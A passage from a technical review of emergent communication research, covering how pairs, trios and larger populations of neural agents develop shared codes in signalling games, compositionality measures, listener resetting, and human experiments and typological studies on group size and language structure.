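When the researchers penalized the speaker for length, by adding 0.5 times the number of symbols to the loss, the average message length fell to 7.2 and common objects got shorter messages. Fewer runs succeeded, and with a large enough penalty the agents could not learn the game. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) describes a later remedy that changes both agents. The speaker is "lazy", because it is penalized for long messages, and the listener is "impatient",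 because it tries to identify the object as early in the message as possible.

### Generalising with a tangled code

The most disputed finding about pairs is that their codes can work for new objects without being compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation between compositionality, as they measured it, and generalisation. They also analysed how one successful code worked. Objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and messages had three symbols, one more than they needed to identify every object, from an alphabet of 100.

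The researchers kept the symbol in one position of each message, shuffled the others across messages, and gave the result to the trained listener. From the third symbol alone, the listener got one attribute right 89 per cent of the time. From the second alone, it got the other attribute right 68 per cent of the time. From the first alone, it could infer almost nothing. Yet when the researchers shuffled only the first symbol, the listener got both attributes right for only 61 per cent of objects. The speaker used 96 different symbols in the second position and 98 in the third, but it needed 100 in each to give every attribute value its own symbol. The listener used the first symbol to resolve the ambiguous cases.

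Compositional codes did have two advantages. They rarely failed to generalise, as 90 per cent of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5 had more than 80 per cent success on new objects. They were also easier for new listeners to learn. The researchers ran 30 games, selected the pairs that got at least 80 per cent of new objects right, froze their speakers and trained new listeners on the messages from scratch. The higher a code's positional disentanglement, the faster new listeners learned it (a correlation of 0.87) and the better they understood messages about new objects (0.80). The correlation with learning speed fell to 0.35 when the new listener had a different architecture.

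Other experiments removed the speaker. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) describes one by Kharitonov and Baroni, who wrote the messages by hand and found that a listener sometimes generalised better from a non-compositional code. By contrast, *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) reports that networks generalised more systematically and agreed more with one another when they learned more compositional languages. The effect of compositionality on a listener therefore seems to depend on the task and the language.

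### Splitting the loss

In *Emergent Communication*, Mathieu Rita, Corentin Tallec and others traced many of these oddities to how the pair trains. They showed that the loss in a Lewis game is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the speaker's code and one that depends on how well the listener has learned it.

Let p(x) be the probability that the game draws object x, π(m | x) the probability that the speaker sends message m for it, and ρ(x | m) the probability that the listener gives to x after reading m. The reconstruction loss is

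L = −E[log ρ(x | m)],

where E is the average over objects and messages. For a given speaker, Bayes' rule gives the best possible listener:

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′),

where the sum runs over all objects. This listener knows how often the speaker uses each message for each object, and divides its probability accordingly. The actual listener's loss on any one message is its loss if it were the best listener, plus a correction:

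−log ρ(x | m) = −log ρ*(x | m) + log [ρ*(x | m) / ρ(x | m)].

Averaging both sides gives

L = H(X | M) + E[KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)].

The information loss, H(X | M), is the uncertainty that remains about the object for someone who knows the code and has read the message. It is zero if every message refers to only one object. The other term, the co-adaptation loss, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far the actual listener's probabilities are from the best listener's. The divergence is zero when they are equal.

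Suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the speaker sends "baba" for both the red square and the red circle but gives each blue object its own message. Half the time the speaker sends "baba", which leaves the listener with two equally likely objects, so the information loss is ½ × log 2, or about 0.35. Suppose also that the listener understands the other messages perfectly but, on reading "baba", gives probability 0.8 to the square and 0.2 to the circle. The best listener would give 0.5 to each, and this mismatch adds about 0.11, for a total loss of 0.46. The listener can remove the 0.11 by learning, but the 0.35 remains unless the speaker sends different messages for the two red objects.

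The listener's gradient comes only from the co-adaptation loss, because the listener cannot make the code less ambiguous. The speaker's gradient comes from both terms, so the speaker has to keep objects distinct in a way its listener currently understands. The same split holds for referential games and for other rewards, including a simple score for a right answer.

### Resetting the listener

The co-adaptation loss can overfit, falling on training objects while rising on others. Rita, Tallec and colleagues used objects with six attributes of ten values each and trained on only 4,000 of the million possible objects. To measure the two losses, they froze both agents and trained a new "probe" listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The probe's loss estimates the information loss, and the rest of the original listener's loss is co-adaptation loss.

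The information loss soon fell to about zero for both training and new objects, so the speaker's code was unambiguous for almost all of them. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but grew on new ones. The listener had overfitted to the training objects, and the speaker was learning from its reactions.

Removing the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's objective lowered generalisation by 15 points compared with the usual equal weights. This loss pushes the speaker towards a code that the listener can learn, so the researchers kept it and limited the overfitting. After every speaker update, they replaced the listener with an untrained one and trained it for a set number of steps before the next update. Fewer than 50 steps left the listener too poorly trained to be useful, and more than 250 let it overfit. In another version, they stopped training each new listener when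 it no longer improved on held-out objects.

| Listener | Success on new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Reset, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Reset, best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

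Weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and layer normalisation rescales its internal signals. Success is the share of attributes a fresh listener got right, so the gains come from better codes rather than better-trained partners. If errors on the six attributes were independent, a listener scoring 0.58 would get the whole object right about 4 per cent of the time, and one scoring 0.95 about 74 per cent.

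When the researchers varied the number of steps, generalisation and topographic similarity rose and fell together. Pairs with continuously trained listeners all overfitted to a similar degree, which may be why Chaabouni and colleagues saw no correlation between the two. With photographs, resetting also helped most when training data were scarce. On a dataset of faces, it raised success from 0.39 to 0.69 when agents trained on a hundredth of the images, but only from 0.94 to 0.97 when they trained on all of them. Topographic similarity is not informative with photographs, so the evidence for more orderly codes comes from the attribute game.

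Resetting the listener also makes it less clear that this is a two-agent setup. Only two agents exist at any moment, but the speaker trains with many listeners in succession, and none of them lasts long enough to develop habits. The improvement might be better understood as the effect of teaching a code to many beginners.

### Variation that hides order

In the doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) offers a different explanation for the low compositionality scores. Conklin argues that ordinary pairs do develop compositional codes, but that these codes vary in ways common in human languages, and the usual measures count that variation as disorder.

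The small game with two shapes and two colours shows how this can happen. In the orderly code, the first syllable gives the shape and the second the colour. Now give each shape two synonyms, "ba" or "mu" for a square and "ki" or "lo" for a circle, and let the speaker use the first of each for red objects and the second for blue ones:

| Object | Without synonyms | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| red square | baba | baba |
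| red circle | kiba | kiba |
| blue square | baki | muki |
| blue circle | kiki | loki |

Anyone with a six-line dictionary could still read every message in the last column one syllable at a time. But the messages for a blue square and a red square now differ in both syllables, even though both objects are squares, and topographic similarity falls from 1 to 0.5.

Conklin measures four kinds of variation, each on a scale from 0 for a perfectly regular code to about 1 for a random one. Synonymy means that one meaning has several forms, and homonymy means that one form has several meanings. Word-order freedom means that part of the meaning can appear in different places in the message. Entanglement means that one place in the message carries two parts of the meaning, the way "went" expresses both going and the past tense. Conklin computes synonymy by dividing the entropy of the symbols that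 express a given meaning by its maximum. If a speaker with 26 symbols writes the name Elsa as A half the time and B the other half, synonymy for Elsa is log 2 / log 26, or about 0.21.

The pairs in Conklin's experiment had to communicate 15,625 simple sentences, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", in messages of up to six symbols. Conklin trained 20 pairs at each of three network sizes. At every size, the pairs correctly communicated more than 97 per cent of held-out sentences on average, and 73 to 82 per cent on a harder test that combined words in ways unlike the training data. Average variation was 0.50 for small networks, 0.56 for medium ones and 0.69 for large ones, well below random but far from regular. Topographic similarity was only 0.14 to 0.21, though even the perfectly regular code that Conklin built for comparison scored just 0.62.

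How much this contradicts Chaabouni and colleagues depends on what "compositional" means. Conklin treats success on new combinations as evidence of compositionality because nobody has explained how else a system could generalise to thousands of new cases. Chaabouni and colleagues require each symbol to refer to one part of the meaning independently of the other symbols. Their three-symbol code, in which the first symbol resolves ambiguities in the other two, fails this requirement, but Conklin could accept it as a compositional code with homonyms. If generalising is enough for compositionality, the claim that pairs reliably develop compositional codes adds little to the earlier finding that they generalise. The more informative results are that the pairs' codes lie between regular and random, and that larger networks tolerate more variation.

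*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) gives some independent support. Its method searches messages for recurring pieces and matches them with pieces of meaning. In several emergent languages, each piece tended to stand for a single element of meaning, as in a compositional code, and this tendency had no obvious correlation with topographic similarity.

Galke and Raviv interpret an earlier version of Conklin's analysis, done with Kenny Smith, as showing that a flaw in topographic similarity was the reason no correlation appeared between compositionality and generalisation. Conklin's thesis supports a weaker conclusion, that regularity predicted success on new sentences early in training but the relationship faded once the codes were regular enough for the task.

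The variation and overfitting accounts can both be true. Conklin's pairs trained on 60 per cent of all possible sentences, while Rita, Tallec and colleagues trained theirs on less than one per cent of their objects. Continuous training is probably good enough when the examples cover most of the possible inputs, and co-adaptation does more damage when they cover very few.

Researchers have not settled on either account. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still relies on topographic similarity and describes it as widely used. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) still describes the codes of pairs trained with REINFORCE as often non-compositional.

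### Choices that a pair forces

Two agents can keep fixed roles or alternate between speaking and listening. Galke, Ram and Raviv found only one experiment with alternating roles in their list, although people can say anything they can understand. They suggest letting the two roles share parameters, for example by using the same vectors for the symbols an agent reads and the symbols it writes. Toquebiau and colleagues do share parameters, and assign the roles at random for each interaction. But alternating roles do not guarantee a single code. The pairs that Lian and colleagues trained without self-talk often ended up with two opposite word orders, one for each direction of communication.

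The experimenter must also choose how much the listener learns between the speaker's updates, which sets the relative learning speed of the two. This choice matters in populations too. Usually both agents update after every batch, and few papers treat this as a decision, though the work on co-adaptation suggests that it is an important one.

Another option is to reset an agent periodically, which Galke and Raviv call the most reliable way to get compositional codes. Resets require extra training because every new listener has to learn the code from the beginning. With a single listener, weight decay without layer normalisation achieved much of the same gain in generalisation, but less of the gain in topographic similarity.

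### What a pair cannot show

Language similarity and conventionality compare the messages of different speakers, so neither is defined for a pair with fixed roles, which has only one speaker. If the roles alternate, the experimenter can compare two speakers, but agreement between them does not show that a convention can spread, because each has learned only from the other.

Dialects need at least two groups, with more contact inside each group than between them. Two pairs trained separately will almost always have different codes, but these codes are more like unrelated languages than dialects, since neither pair has had a reason to adjust to the other.

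Experiments with pairs can show a little about newcomers. Chaabouni and colleagues measured how easily a new listener learns an existing code, but they froze the speakers, so the newcomers could not change the language. Resetting the listener during training does let newcomers influence the speaker, but the speaker is never replaced, and no listener later teaches the code to another agent.

A pair also lacks the pressure that comes from having many partners, because the listener has to learn only one speaker's habits, however odd they are. Galke, Ram and Raviv argue that people in larger groups cannot remember a separate way of talking for each partner, and so settle on more transparent languages.

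## From two agents to three

Adding a third agent gives every agent a second partner. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this with a game small enough that all its solutions can be listed by hand. Two agents learned to play it perfectly, but in about half the runs they interpreted the same signals in opposite ways. This almost never happened with three agents who all played with each other.

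### Two agents in separate rooms

The agents play Lewis's signalling game with two states, red and green, and two actions, opening and closing a switch. In each episode, one member of the population speaks and another listens, and over time every agent plays both roles. Both get 1 if the action is right for the state and −1 if it is wrong, but they do not know in advance which action is right for which state. They sit in separate rooms, so the speaker never sees the action and the listener never sees the state, even after the episode.

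These agents are tables of running totals rather than neural networks. When speaking, an agent adds each reward to its total for that signal in that state. When listening, it adds the reward to a separate total for that signal and that action. It therefore learns which signals work for red and which action works for each signal, but it never learns which action suits red. In both roles, agents favour choices with high totals, and they explore at random less and less over the first 5,000 episodes. A speaker that has no suitable signal for a state invents one, and agents forget signals they have not used in their last 20 episodes.

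Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent 1 says "ba" for red and "ki" for green, and agent 2 does the reverse. Each has learned to respond to the other's words, so agent 2 opens the switch when it hears "ba", and agent 1 opens it when it hears "ki". Every episode succeeds. But agent 1 would close the switch if it heard its own word for red. And if agent 2 assumed that "ba" meant the same to both of them, it would wrongly conclude that green calls for opening the switch. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding.

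To see whether such misunderstandings matter, they let each population play 10,000 episodes, changed who could meet whom, and let it play 10,000 more. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. Besides the reward, they recorded how often the speaker's intent was met, meaning that the listener responded to the signal as the speaker itself would have.

| Starting population | Reward after 10,000 episodes | Intent met | Change | Reward after 10,000 more |
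|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all meeting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, one pairing barred | 0.99 | 0.50 | The barred pair may meet | 0.71 |

Agents lose a point for a wrong answer, so a reward of 0.80 means that 90 per cent of episodes succeeded, and 0.71 means about 86 per cent.

The average of 0.49 for two agents combines two opposite outcomes. In about 40 per cent of runs the speaker's intent was nearly always met, and in another 40 per cent it almost never was. The pairs that agreed took in the third agent without trouble. Most of the others never got back to full reward.

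Three agents that all interacted with one another learned more slowly at first than two did, with an average reward of 0.36 over the first 100 episodes against 0.60. But they developed a code that a fourth agent could learn. When the fourth agent joined, the reward fell to 0.82 and then recovered.

### Why the third agent forces agreement

The agents nearly always end up with two signals, so two choices determine each agent's behaviour. An agent's speaking rule, s, is 0 if the agent says "ba" for red and "ki" for green, and 1 if it does the reverse. Its listening rule, l, is 0 if the agent responds to "ba" with the action that suits red and to "ki" with the action that suits green, and 1 if it does the reverse. When agent 1 speaks to agent 2, they succeed every time if l_2 = s_1 and fail every time otherwise.

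With two agents who take turns, full reward requires

l_2 = s_1 and l_1 = s_2.

This fixes the listening rules but leaves both speaking rules free. The agents speak alike in two of the four combinations of s_1 and s_2, and in opposite ways in the other two. If learning favours neither outcome, half of all pairs will end in a misunderstanding, which is about what the experiment found.

With three agents who all meet, full reward requires

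l_1 = s_2 = s_3, l_2 = s_1 = s_3 and l_3 = s_1 = s_2.

Agent 3 uses the same listening rule for both of its partners, so agents 1 and 2 must speak alike. Agent 1 also uses one listening rule for both partners, so agents 2 and 3 must speak alike. All three agents therefore share one speaking rule and one listening rule. The proof works for any larger population in which every agent meets every other, since any two agents have a third who listens to both.

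Now bar agents 1 and 2 from meeting. The remaining requirements are

l_3 = s_1 = s_2 and l_1 = l_2 = s_3.

Agents 1 and 2 still speak alike because agent 3 listens to both, but agent 3 need not speak as they do. In half the solutions, agent 3 speaks the opposite code. Communication works until agents 1 and 2 meet. They then misunderstand each other, because both speak one code but expect to hear the other. The same happens in a population of any size split into two groups, where agents meet only those in the other group. When Kondylidis and colleagues tried this with two groups of two, about half the runs ended in misunderstandings.

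The result depends on which agents meet. Two agents with a common partner have to speak alike, and so do agents joined by a chain of such pairs. If the whole population is connected, all agents must therefore use a single code whenever the meetings contain a closed loop with an odd number of agents. Three agents who all meet form the smallest such loop, but a ring of five would also do. Kondylidis and colleagues list two necessary conditions, at least three agents and meetings between all of them, but the proof shows that the second is stricter than it needs to be. Their practical advice for larger populations is looser too. They suggest using three agents who all meet as a detection team, and treating any agent who communicates successfully with one of the three as sharing the code.

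The proof also predicts the average reward when barred pairs finally meet. Three agents form six combinations of speaker and listener, and in a misunderstanding two of these fail, agent 1 speaking to agent 2 and the reverse. The average reward is then (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If the average reward is 0.33 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, the overall average is 0.67, compared with 0.71 in the experiment. With two groups of two, four of the twelve combinations fail, so the prediction is again 0.67, and the experiment gave 0.68.

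Those populations had 10,000 episodes to repair the code but hardly improved because of the learning rule. Agent 1's word for red gained about a thousand points in the first half of the run, but it now earns 1 with agent 3 and −1 with agent 2, so its total stays the same on average.

A newcomer can do more to repair a misunderstanding. When a third agent joins a pair that misunderstand each other, each old signal fails as often as it succeeds for the newcomer, so it is likely to invent new ones, which the old pair can learn from scratch. The newcomer can then speak to both, but it still cannot understand both, because they use the same two signals in opposite ways. One combination in six would keep failing, so the average over all runs would be 0.83, close to the 0.80 in the table. The average vocabulary in these populations also grew, from 2.03 signals to 2.75.

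The proof covers agents that already earn full reward. It does not guarantee that three agents will get there, though nearly all did in the experiment. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same pattern when the two states carried unequal rewards, and with three states and three actions. The proof covers both cases because it only compares rules, however many there are. With three states there are six possible speaking rules, so two agents who settle on theirs independently would agree one time in six.

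### The same step with neural networks

Researchers had already found a sharp difference between groups of two and three neural agents. They test for a shared code by having an agent play with a copy of itself, which shows whether it understands messages the same way it uses them. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019), two agents each saw a random half of a picture, and after exchanging messages both had to pick the right caption out of ten. Agents trained in a pair did well together but scored at chance, 10 per cent, with a copy of themselves. In groups of three, four, five, eight and ten where every agent played with every other, agents understood their copies as well as they understood their partners. Agents at every group size reached an average success of 75 per cent after 150,000 to 200,000 games each, so larger groups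 did not need more games per agent.

Random roles alone do not make agents agree, as Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) showed in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*. One agent in their game holds a fruit and the other holds two tools, such as a knife and a spoon. They exchange messages until one of them picks the better tool for the fruit. The game assigns the objects and the first turn at random, so neither agent can specialise. The pair picked the better tool 97 per cent of the time, but an agent playing with its copy did so 67 per cent of the time. Pairs trained without any messages scored 88 per cent just by knowing which tools are useful in general, so an agent's own messages misled it when it played with its copy.

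Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, compared a third agent with the other obvious remedy, talking to oneself. Two agents move around a small grid with two items on it. Each can see the score of only one item, and they win if both pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step each agent sends one of four symbols. Success rates were:

| Training | With the partner (%) | With a copy of itself (%) | Language similarity |
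|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7 | 6.5 | 0.22 |
| Two agents, with self-play | 96.8 | 96.8 | 0.60 |
| Three agents | 97.7 | 94.4 | 0.53 |

Self-play can replace the third agent because it adds the requirement l_1 = s_1. Since l_1 must also equal s_2, the two speaking rules have to match. Self-play by just one of the two agents would be enough. The same reasoning explains why self-talk helped the pairs of agents studied by Lian and colleagues.

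The last column shows that agents can share a code without using it identically. Three agents that understood their own copies 94 per cent of the time had a language similarity of only 0.53. With long messages, two agents can say things differently and still be understood, which is not possible in the two-signal game.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also prove that if three neural agents all succeed with one another, then agents 1 and 2 must speak at least as similarly as agent 3's tolerance requires. They define this tolerance as the lowest similarity to agent 1 that any partner could have while still doing well with agent 3. But agent 2 is such a partner, so the inequality is true by definition. How informative it is depends on a separate assumption, that success falls as a partner's language moves away from the one the listener knows.

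The two-signal proof makes a similar assumption, that a listener applies one rule to every speaker. If there are plenty of signals, a listener can learn a different code for each speaker. The fixed-role listeners of Toquebiau and colleagues did this, while their two-way agents converged on a single code.

In one experiment, 15 agents were arranged in a ring and each met only its two neighbours. Because 15 is odd, the proof would require a single code if listeners tolerated no variation. These listeners tolerated some, and without self-play the agents did not develop a common code. An agent's messages could resemble those of a non-neighbour more than those of its own partner. This fits the rule about common partners, since agents two places apart share a partner and neighbours do not. Small differences that each listener can tolerate may add up to a large one around a long ring.

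Two trios trained separately can settle on different codes, just as two pairs can, so agreement within a population doesn't necessarily extend to other populations. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), messages raised accuracy by 0.288 within pairs and by 0.001 between agents from different pairs.

### More observers are not more partners

Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, also reports a sharp change at three agents, but for a different reason. The agents watch simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The speed of the slide depends on friction and the height of the bounce on elasticity. Each property has five levels, so there are 25 kinds of ball, and five are held out of training. Each speaker sends two symbols from an alphabet of five. The listener receives messages about two balls and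 has to say which is more elastic and which has more friction.

In the conditions with three or four agents, the speakers each see only part of the video. Four speakers, for example, get two of its eight frames each. The listener then reads all their messages side by side. A run counts as compositional if its positional disentanglement is above 0.4. The last column gives success on the held-out balls:

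| Condition | Symbols per ball | Possible messages | Compositional runs | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two agents" | 2 | 25 | 43 of 80 (54%) | 76.7 |
| One speaker, longer message | 4 | 625 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 87.1 |
| Three agents | 6 | 15,625 | 20 of 20 | 98.1 |
| Four agents | 8 | 390,625 | 80 of 80 | 98.3 |

Kaszyński concludes that compositional codes come from having several independent speakers who each have to compress a partial view. Which part each speaker sees does not seem to matter. All 20 runs still produced compositional codes when the four speakers got random frames instead of consecutive ones, which let one speaker watch the slide and another the bounce.

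The two setups differ in more than the number of agents. The "two agents" are one speaker for each of the two balls, and each sees the whole video of its ball. Going from two agents to three therefore replaces one full view of a ball with three partial views and triples the number of symbols.

The test of a lone speaker with a longer message was meant to rule out message capacity as the cause, but that speaker had only four symbols, while the four speakers had eight in total. Extra symbols made a lone speaker less likely to develop a compositional code, so capacity alone is probably not the explanation. A lone speaker with eight symbols would be the proper test.

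Kaszyński also computes positional disentanglement differently from Chaabouni and colleagues, dividing by the information that a symbol carries about its main property instead of by the entropy of the position. A symbol with 2 bits of entropy that carries 0.1 bits about friction and nothing about elasticity scores 0.05 on the original measure and 1 on Kaszyński's. Speakers who see only a fragment of the video, and can say little about either property, may therefore find it easier to score highly on Kaszyński's measure.

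The proof about partners does not apply to these speakers. They never listen, and the listener receives each speaker's symbols in a separate place, so it can interpret each speaker by a different rule. The third symbol of the alphabet could mean high friction from one speaker and low elasticity from another without confusion. Adding a speaker gives the listener more evidence about the ball but does not push the speakers towards a common code.

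In every condition, each speaker trained with three listeners at once, and Kaszyński replaced all three with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data. Without the replacements, only 20 per cent of two-agent runs were compositional. The experiment therefore treats partners the same way throughout and varies the observers. Kondylidis and colleagues varied the partners instead, and every speaker in their game sees the whole state. Their result is about whether speakers share a code, while Kaszyński's is about whether each symbol consistently refers to one property.

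Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from having four networks look at the video, not from the language. A model that compared the two videos directly, without messages, got about 90 per cent right, less than the four speakers did.

Outside the ramp videos, the effect on compositionality held up better than the effect on accuracy. Kaszyński also simulated collisions between two identical-looking balls, where the agents had to compare mass ratios and elasticity. With four speakers, all 20 runs were compositional with video features from a small image model, as were all 20 with features from a model trained on video. With a larger image model, 13 of 20 were.

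In another test the agents had to match photographs by category. On categories they had not seen in training, they scored 27.5 per cent. Chance is 20 per cent, and comparing image features scores 50 per cent. Kaszyński attributes the low score to the agents memorising a code for each category, which is useless for new ones.

With camera footage of real falling objects, the share of compositional runs rose from 20 per cent with one agent to 30 with two and 90 with four. But the agents judged both properties correctly 51, 55 and 53 per cent of the time respectively, so accuracy did not clearly improve as compositional codes became more common.

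## Larger groups of people, and the neural populations that did not follow

Three agents that all interact with one another have to share a code, but that code need not be orderly. The reasons to expect more order in larger populations come from a laboratory experiment with people and from comparisons of human languages.

### Groups of four and groups of eight

In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had 144 Dutch-speaking adults invent languages in 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. Participants had to communicate about 23 animated scenes, each showing one of four unfamiliar shapes moving in a straight line from the centre of the screen. The shape in each scene also had its own blue pattern, so a group could either describe shapes and directions systematically or give every scene its own name. Participants could only type, using five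 vowels, ten consonants and a hyphen.

A session lasted about five hours and ran like this:

1. The group made up names for eight of the scenes and saw each name three times.
2. The group split into pairs for a round of 23 interactions. One partner typed a description of a scene, the other had to pick that scene out of eight, and they took turns at each role.
3. Everyone changed partners for the next round. Each round also added three new scenes, until there were 23 in round 6.
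4. After seven rounds of communication, everyone described all the scenes alone as a test. Seven more rounds and a second test followed.

Each participant had 14 × 23 = 322 interactions, whatever the size of the group, but any two people met only twice in a group of eight, compared with four or five times in a group of four.

The researchers measured agreement within a group the way studies of neural agents measure language similarity. They measured structure separately for each participant, using a measure close to topographic similarity. The difference between two scenes is the angle between their directions divided by 180 degrees, plus 1 if their shapes differ. Scenes with motion at 30 and 120 degrees are therefore 0.5 apart if they show the same shape and 1.5 apart if they show different shapes.

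All the groups started with unrelated names, and many ended up with something like a grammar. One participant in a group of eight typed "wowo-ik" for a shape moving up and to the right, where "wowo" named the shape, "i" meant up and "k" meant right. Structure increased faster in the groups of eight, and the correlation used to measure it was 0.11 higher for their final languages than for those of the groups of four (p = 0.006).

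The larger groups did not do significantly better on anything else. By the end, groups of four and groups of eight were about equally accurate and agreed about equally well on their labels, even though each member of a group of eight had more than twice as many partners to agree with and had spent about half as much time with each. The groups of eight also resembled one another more on every measure. Some groups of four developed very systematic languages, while others never got beyond unrelated names. The researchers attribute this variation to chance, which they say has more influence in a small group.

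### Why more people might mean more structure

Raviv and colleagues think that larger groups develop more structure because their members face more varied input. Someone who meets seven partners comes across more names for the same scene than someone who meets three, and when there are too many to remember, it is easier to look for a pattern. The data fit this explanation, since the more a group's labels varied in one round, the more its structure increased in the next. Structure also increased more when partners had met less often, but this effect was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the variety of labels.

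However, the way the researchers measured variety makes the explanation hard to test. For each scene, they found the most typical label and added up its differences from all the others. Suppose everyone in a group uses a different label in a test round, and any two labels differ by half their letters. The total is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for a group of four and 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 for a group of eight. Because this total tends to grow with group size, and the analysis did not include group size as a separate factor, the link between variety and structure could partly reflect something else about larger groups.

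Other work suggests that varied input is not enough by itself to produce structure. A couple of earlier studies, including *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* (2015), had people learn a language individually from different speakers and found no effect. *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* (2025) cites evidence that people find it harder to identify words when they hear several speakers instead of one. Varied input may lead to structure only when people also have to make themselves understood by all those speakers.

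### Do languages with more speakers have simpler grammars?

The best-known evidence from real languages is in Lupyan and Dale's *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure* (2010). They combined a database of grammatical features with population figures for 2,236 languages and looked at 28 features, mostly to do with inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark things like tense or case. Languages differ greatly in their inflection. Yagua, spoken in Peru, has five past-tense endings for different distances in time, including one for events a few hours ago and another for events the day before.

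The number of speakers, and to a lesser extent the language's geographic area and number of neighbouring languages, predicted 26 of the 28 features. Languages with more speakers generally had fewer inflections and used separate words instead. For 23 of the features, the pattern remained after Lupyan and Dale took language family into account. They suggest that adults find elaborate inflections hard to learn, and that languages with many speakers have more adult learners, who fail to pass these inflections on. This is the linguistic niche hypothesis.

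The laboratory experiment tests a different explanation. Nobody joined a group late and everyone met everyone else in their group, so neither adult learners nor a looser social network can explain the gain in structure. Raviv and colleagues also measured how systematically labels matched meanings, whereas Lupyan and Dale counted inflections. A language with dozens of endings could still be perfectly systematic if each ending always meant the same thing.

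Later studies have cast doubt on the pattern in real languages. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, analysed 1,291 languages using a newer database. They gave each language one score for how much of its grammar consists of prefixes, suffixes and the like, and another for how many distinctions the grammar obliges speakers to make, such as the choice in Māori between a "we" that includes the listener and one that does not. Related languages often inherit similar grammars, so they are not independent tests. The researchers therefore modelled how closely the languages were related and how near they were to one another.

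Ancestry explained 92 per cent of the variation in the first score and 68 per cent in the second. Languages with more native speakers had slightly more complex grammars. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of speakers went with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in the first score and 0.10 in the second. Shcherbakova and colleagues also reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's data and found a very weak relationship in the expected direction, with more speakers going with simpler grammars (−0.02). They found no relationship when they excluded languages for which the database covered less than 35 per cent of the features.

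Other researchers have questioned the role of adult learners. *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers* (2019) reported that the proportion of non-native speakers seemingly has no influence on language structure. A follow-up, *Still No Evidence for an Effect of the Proportion of Non-Native Speakers* (Koplenig, 2024), used nearly 1.5 billion words of text in 1,104 languages and measured complexity by how hard the text was for language models to predict. Again, large numbers of non-native speakers had no effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of speakers.

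Results may also depend on which part of the grammar researchers examine, as *Language Structures May Adapt to the Sociolinguistic Environment* (2018) notes in its subtitle. Shcherbakova and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In one, the number of grammatical cases was unrelated to the number of speakers but lower in languages with more non-native speakers. In the other, verbs were less complex in languages with more speakers and in languages with more non-native speakers.

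The laboratory experiment is therefore the better benchmark for neural populations, though it compared only two group sizes on one task. The larger groups developed more structured languages but did not communicate more successfully.

### Early neural populations

According to Raviv and colleagues, some older simulations found that population size mattered a lot, while others found that it mattered little or not at all. The first neural studies seemed more encouraging.

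Tieleman and colleagues trained communities of autoencoders. At each step they drew one encoder and one decoder at random and trained them together on an image, so over time every encoder worked with every decoder. Communities had up to 32 encoders and 32 decoders for handwritten digits, and up to eight of each for small photographs in 100 categories. The encoder's message to the decoder was a list of real numbers, which let gradients pass directly from decoder to encoder.

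Larger communities were worse at reconstructing the images, but their messages were better at conveying what the images showed. The researchers froze the encoders and trained a simple classifier to recognise the digit or category from the message alone. For digits, its accuracy mostly rose with community size. For photographs, it did not clearly improve beyond two to four members. Communities also did better than the same number of autoencoders trained separately, though the absolute gains were small.

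However, the decoders did not have to understand a single shared code. Tieleman and colleagues trained another classifier to identify which encoder had produced a message. With 16 encoders, it was right 9 per cent of the time for digits, close to the 6 per cent expected by chance. For photographs it was right every time, whatever the size of the community, so a decoder could learn a separate code for each encoder. The researchers added a penalty that trained the encoders to become indistinguishable, so the penalty, as well as the number of partners, may have contributed to the improvements.

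In *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019), agents used messages made of symbols to play a referential game with images of geometric shapes. Each population had two, six or ten agents, half of them speakers and half listeners. Each agent trained for four periods of about a million steps, with a randomly assigned partner in each period. In the populations of two, the partner was always the same.

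To test the agents, Fitzgerald paired a speaker with a listener from a separate population of the same size, kept the parts of their networks that process images, and erased the parts that handle language. The new pairs then had to develop a code for unfamiliar images. Pairs from populations of six and ten learned faster and reached higher accuracy than pairs from populations of two, but six did better than ten. Fitzgerald suggests this is because a larger population is more sparsely connected when each agent has a fixed number of partners. The experiment tested only four pairs, and it measured how useful the agents' image processing was for a new language, not the structure of the old one.

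Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, reused the game of Kottur and colleagues, in which one agent asks questions to find out two attributes of an object that only the other agent can see. They trained five questioners and five answerers in random pairs. After every 25,000 passes through the data, they replaced one questioner and one answerer with untrained agents. They also made the test harder by holding out every object with certain combinations of attributes, such as all green dotted objects.

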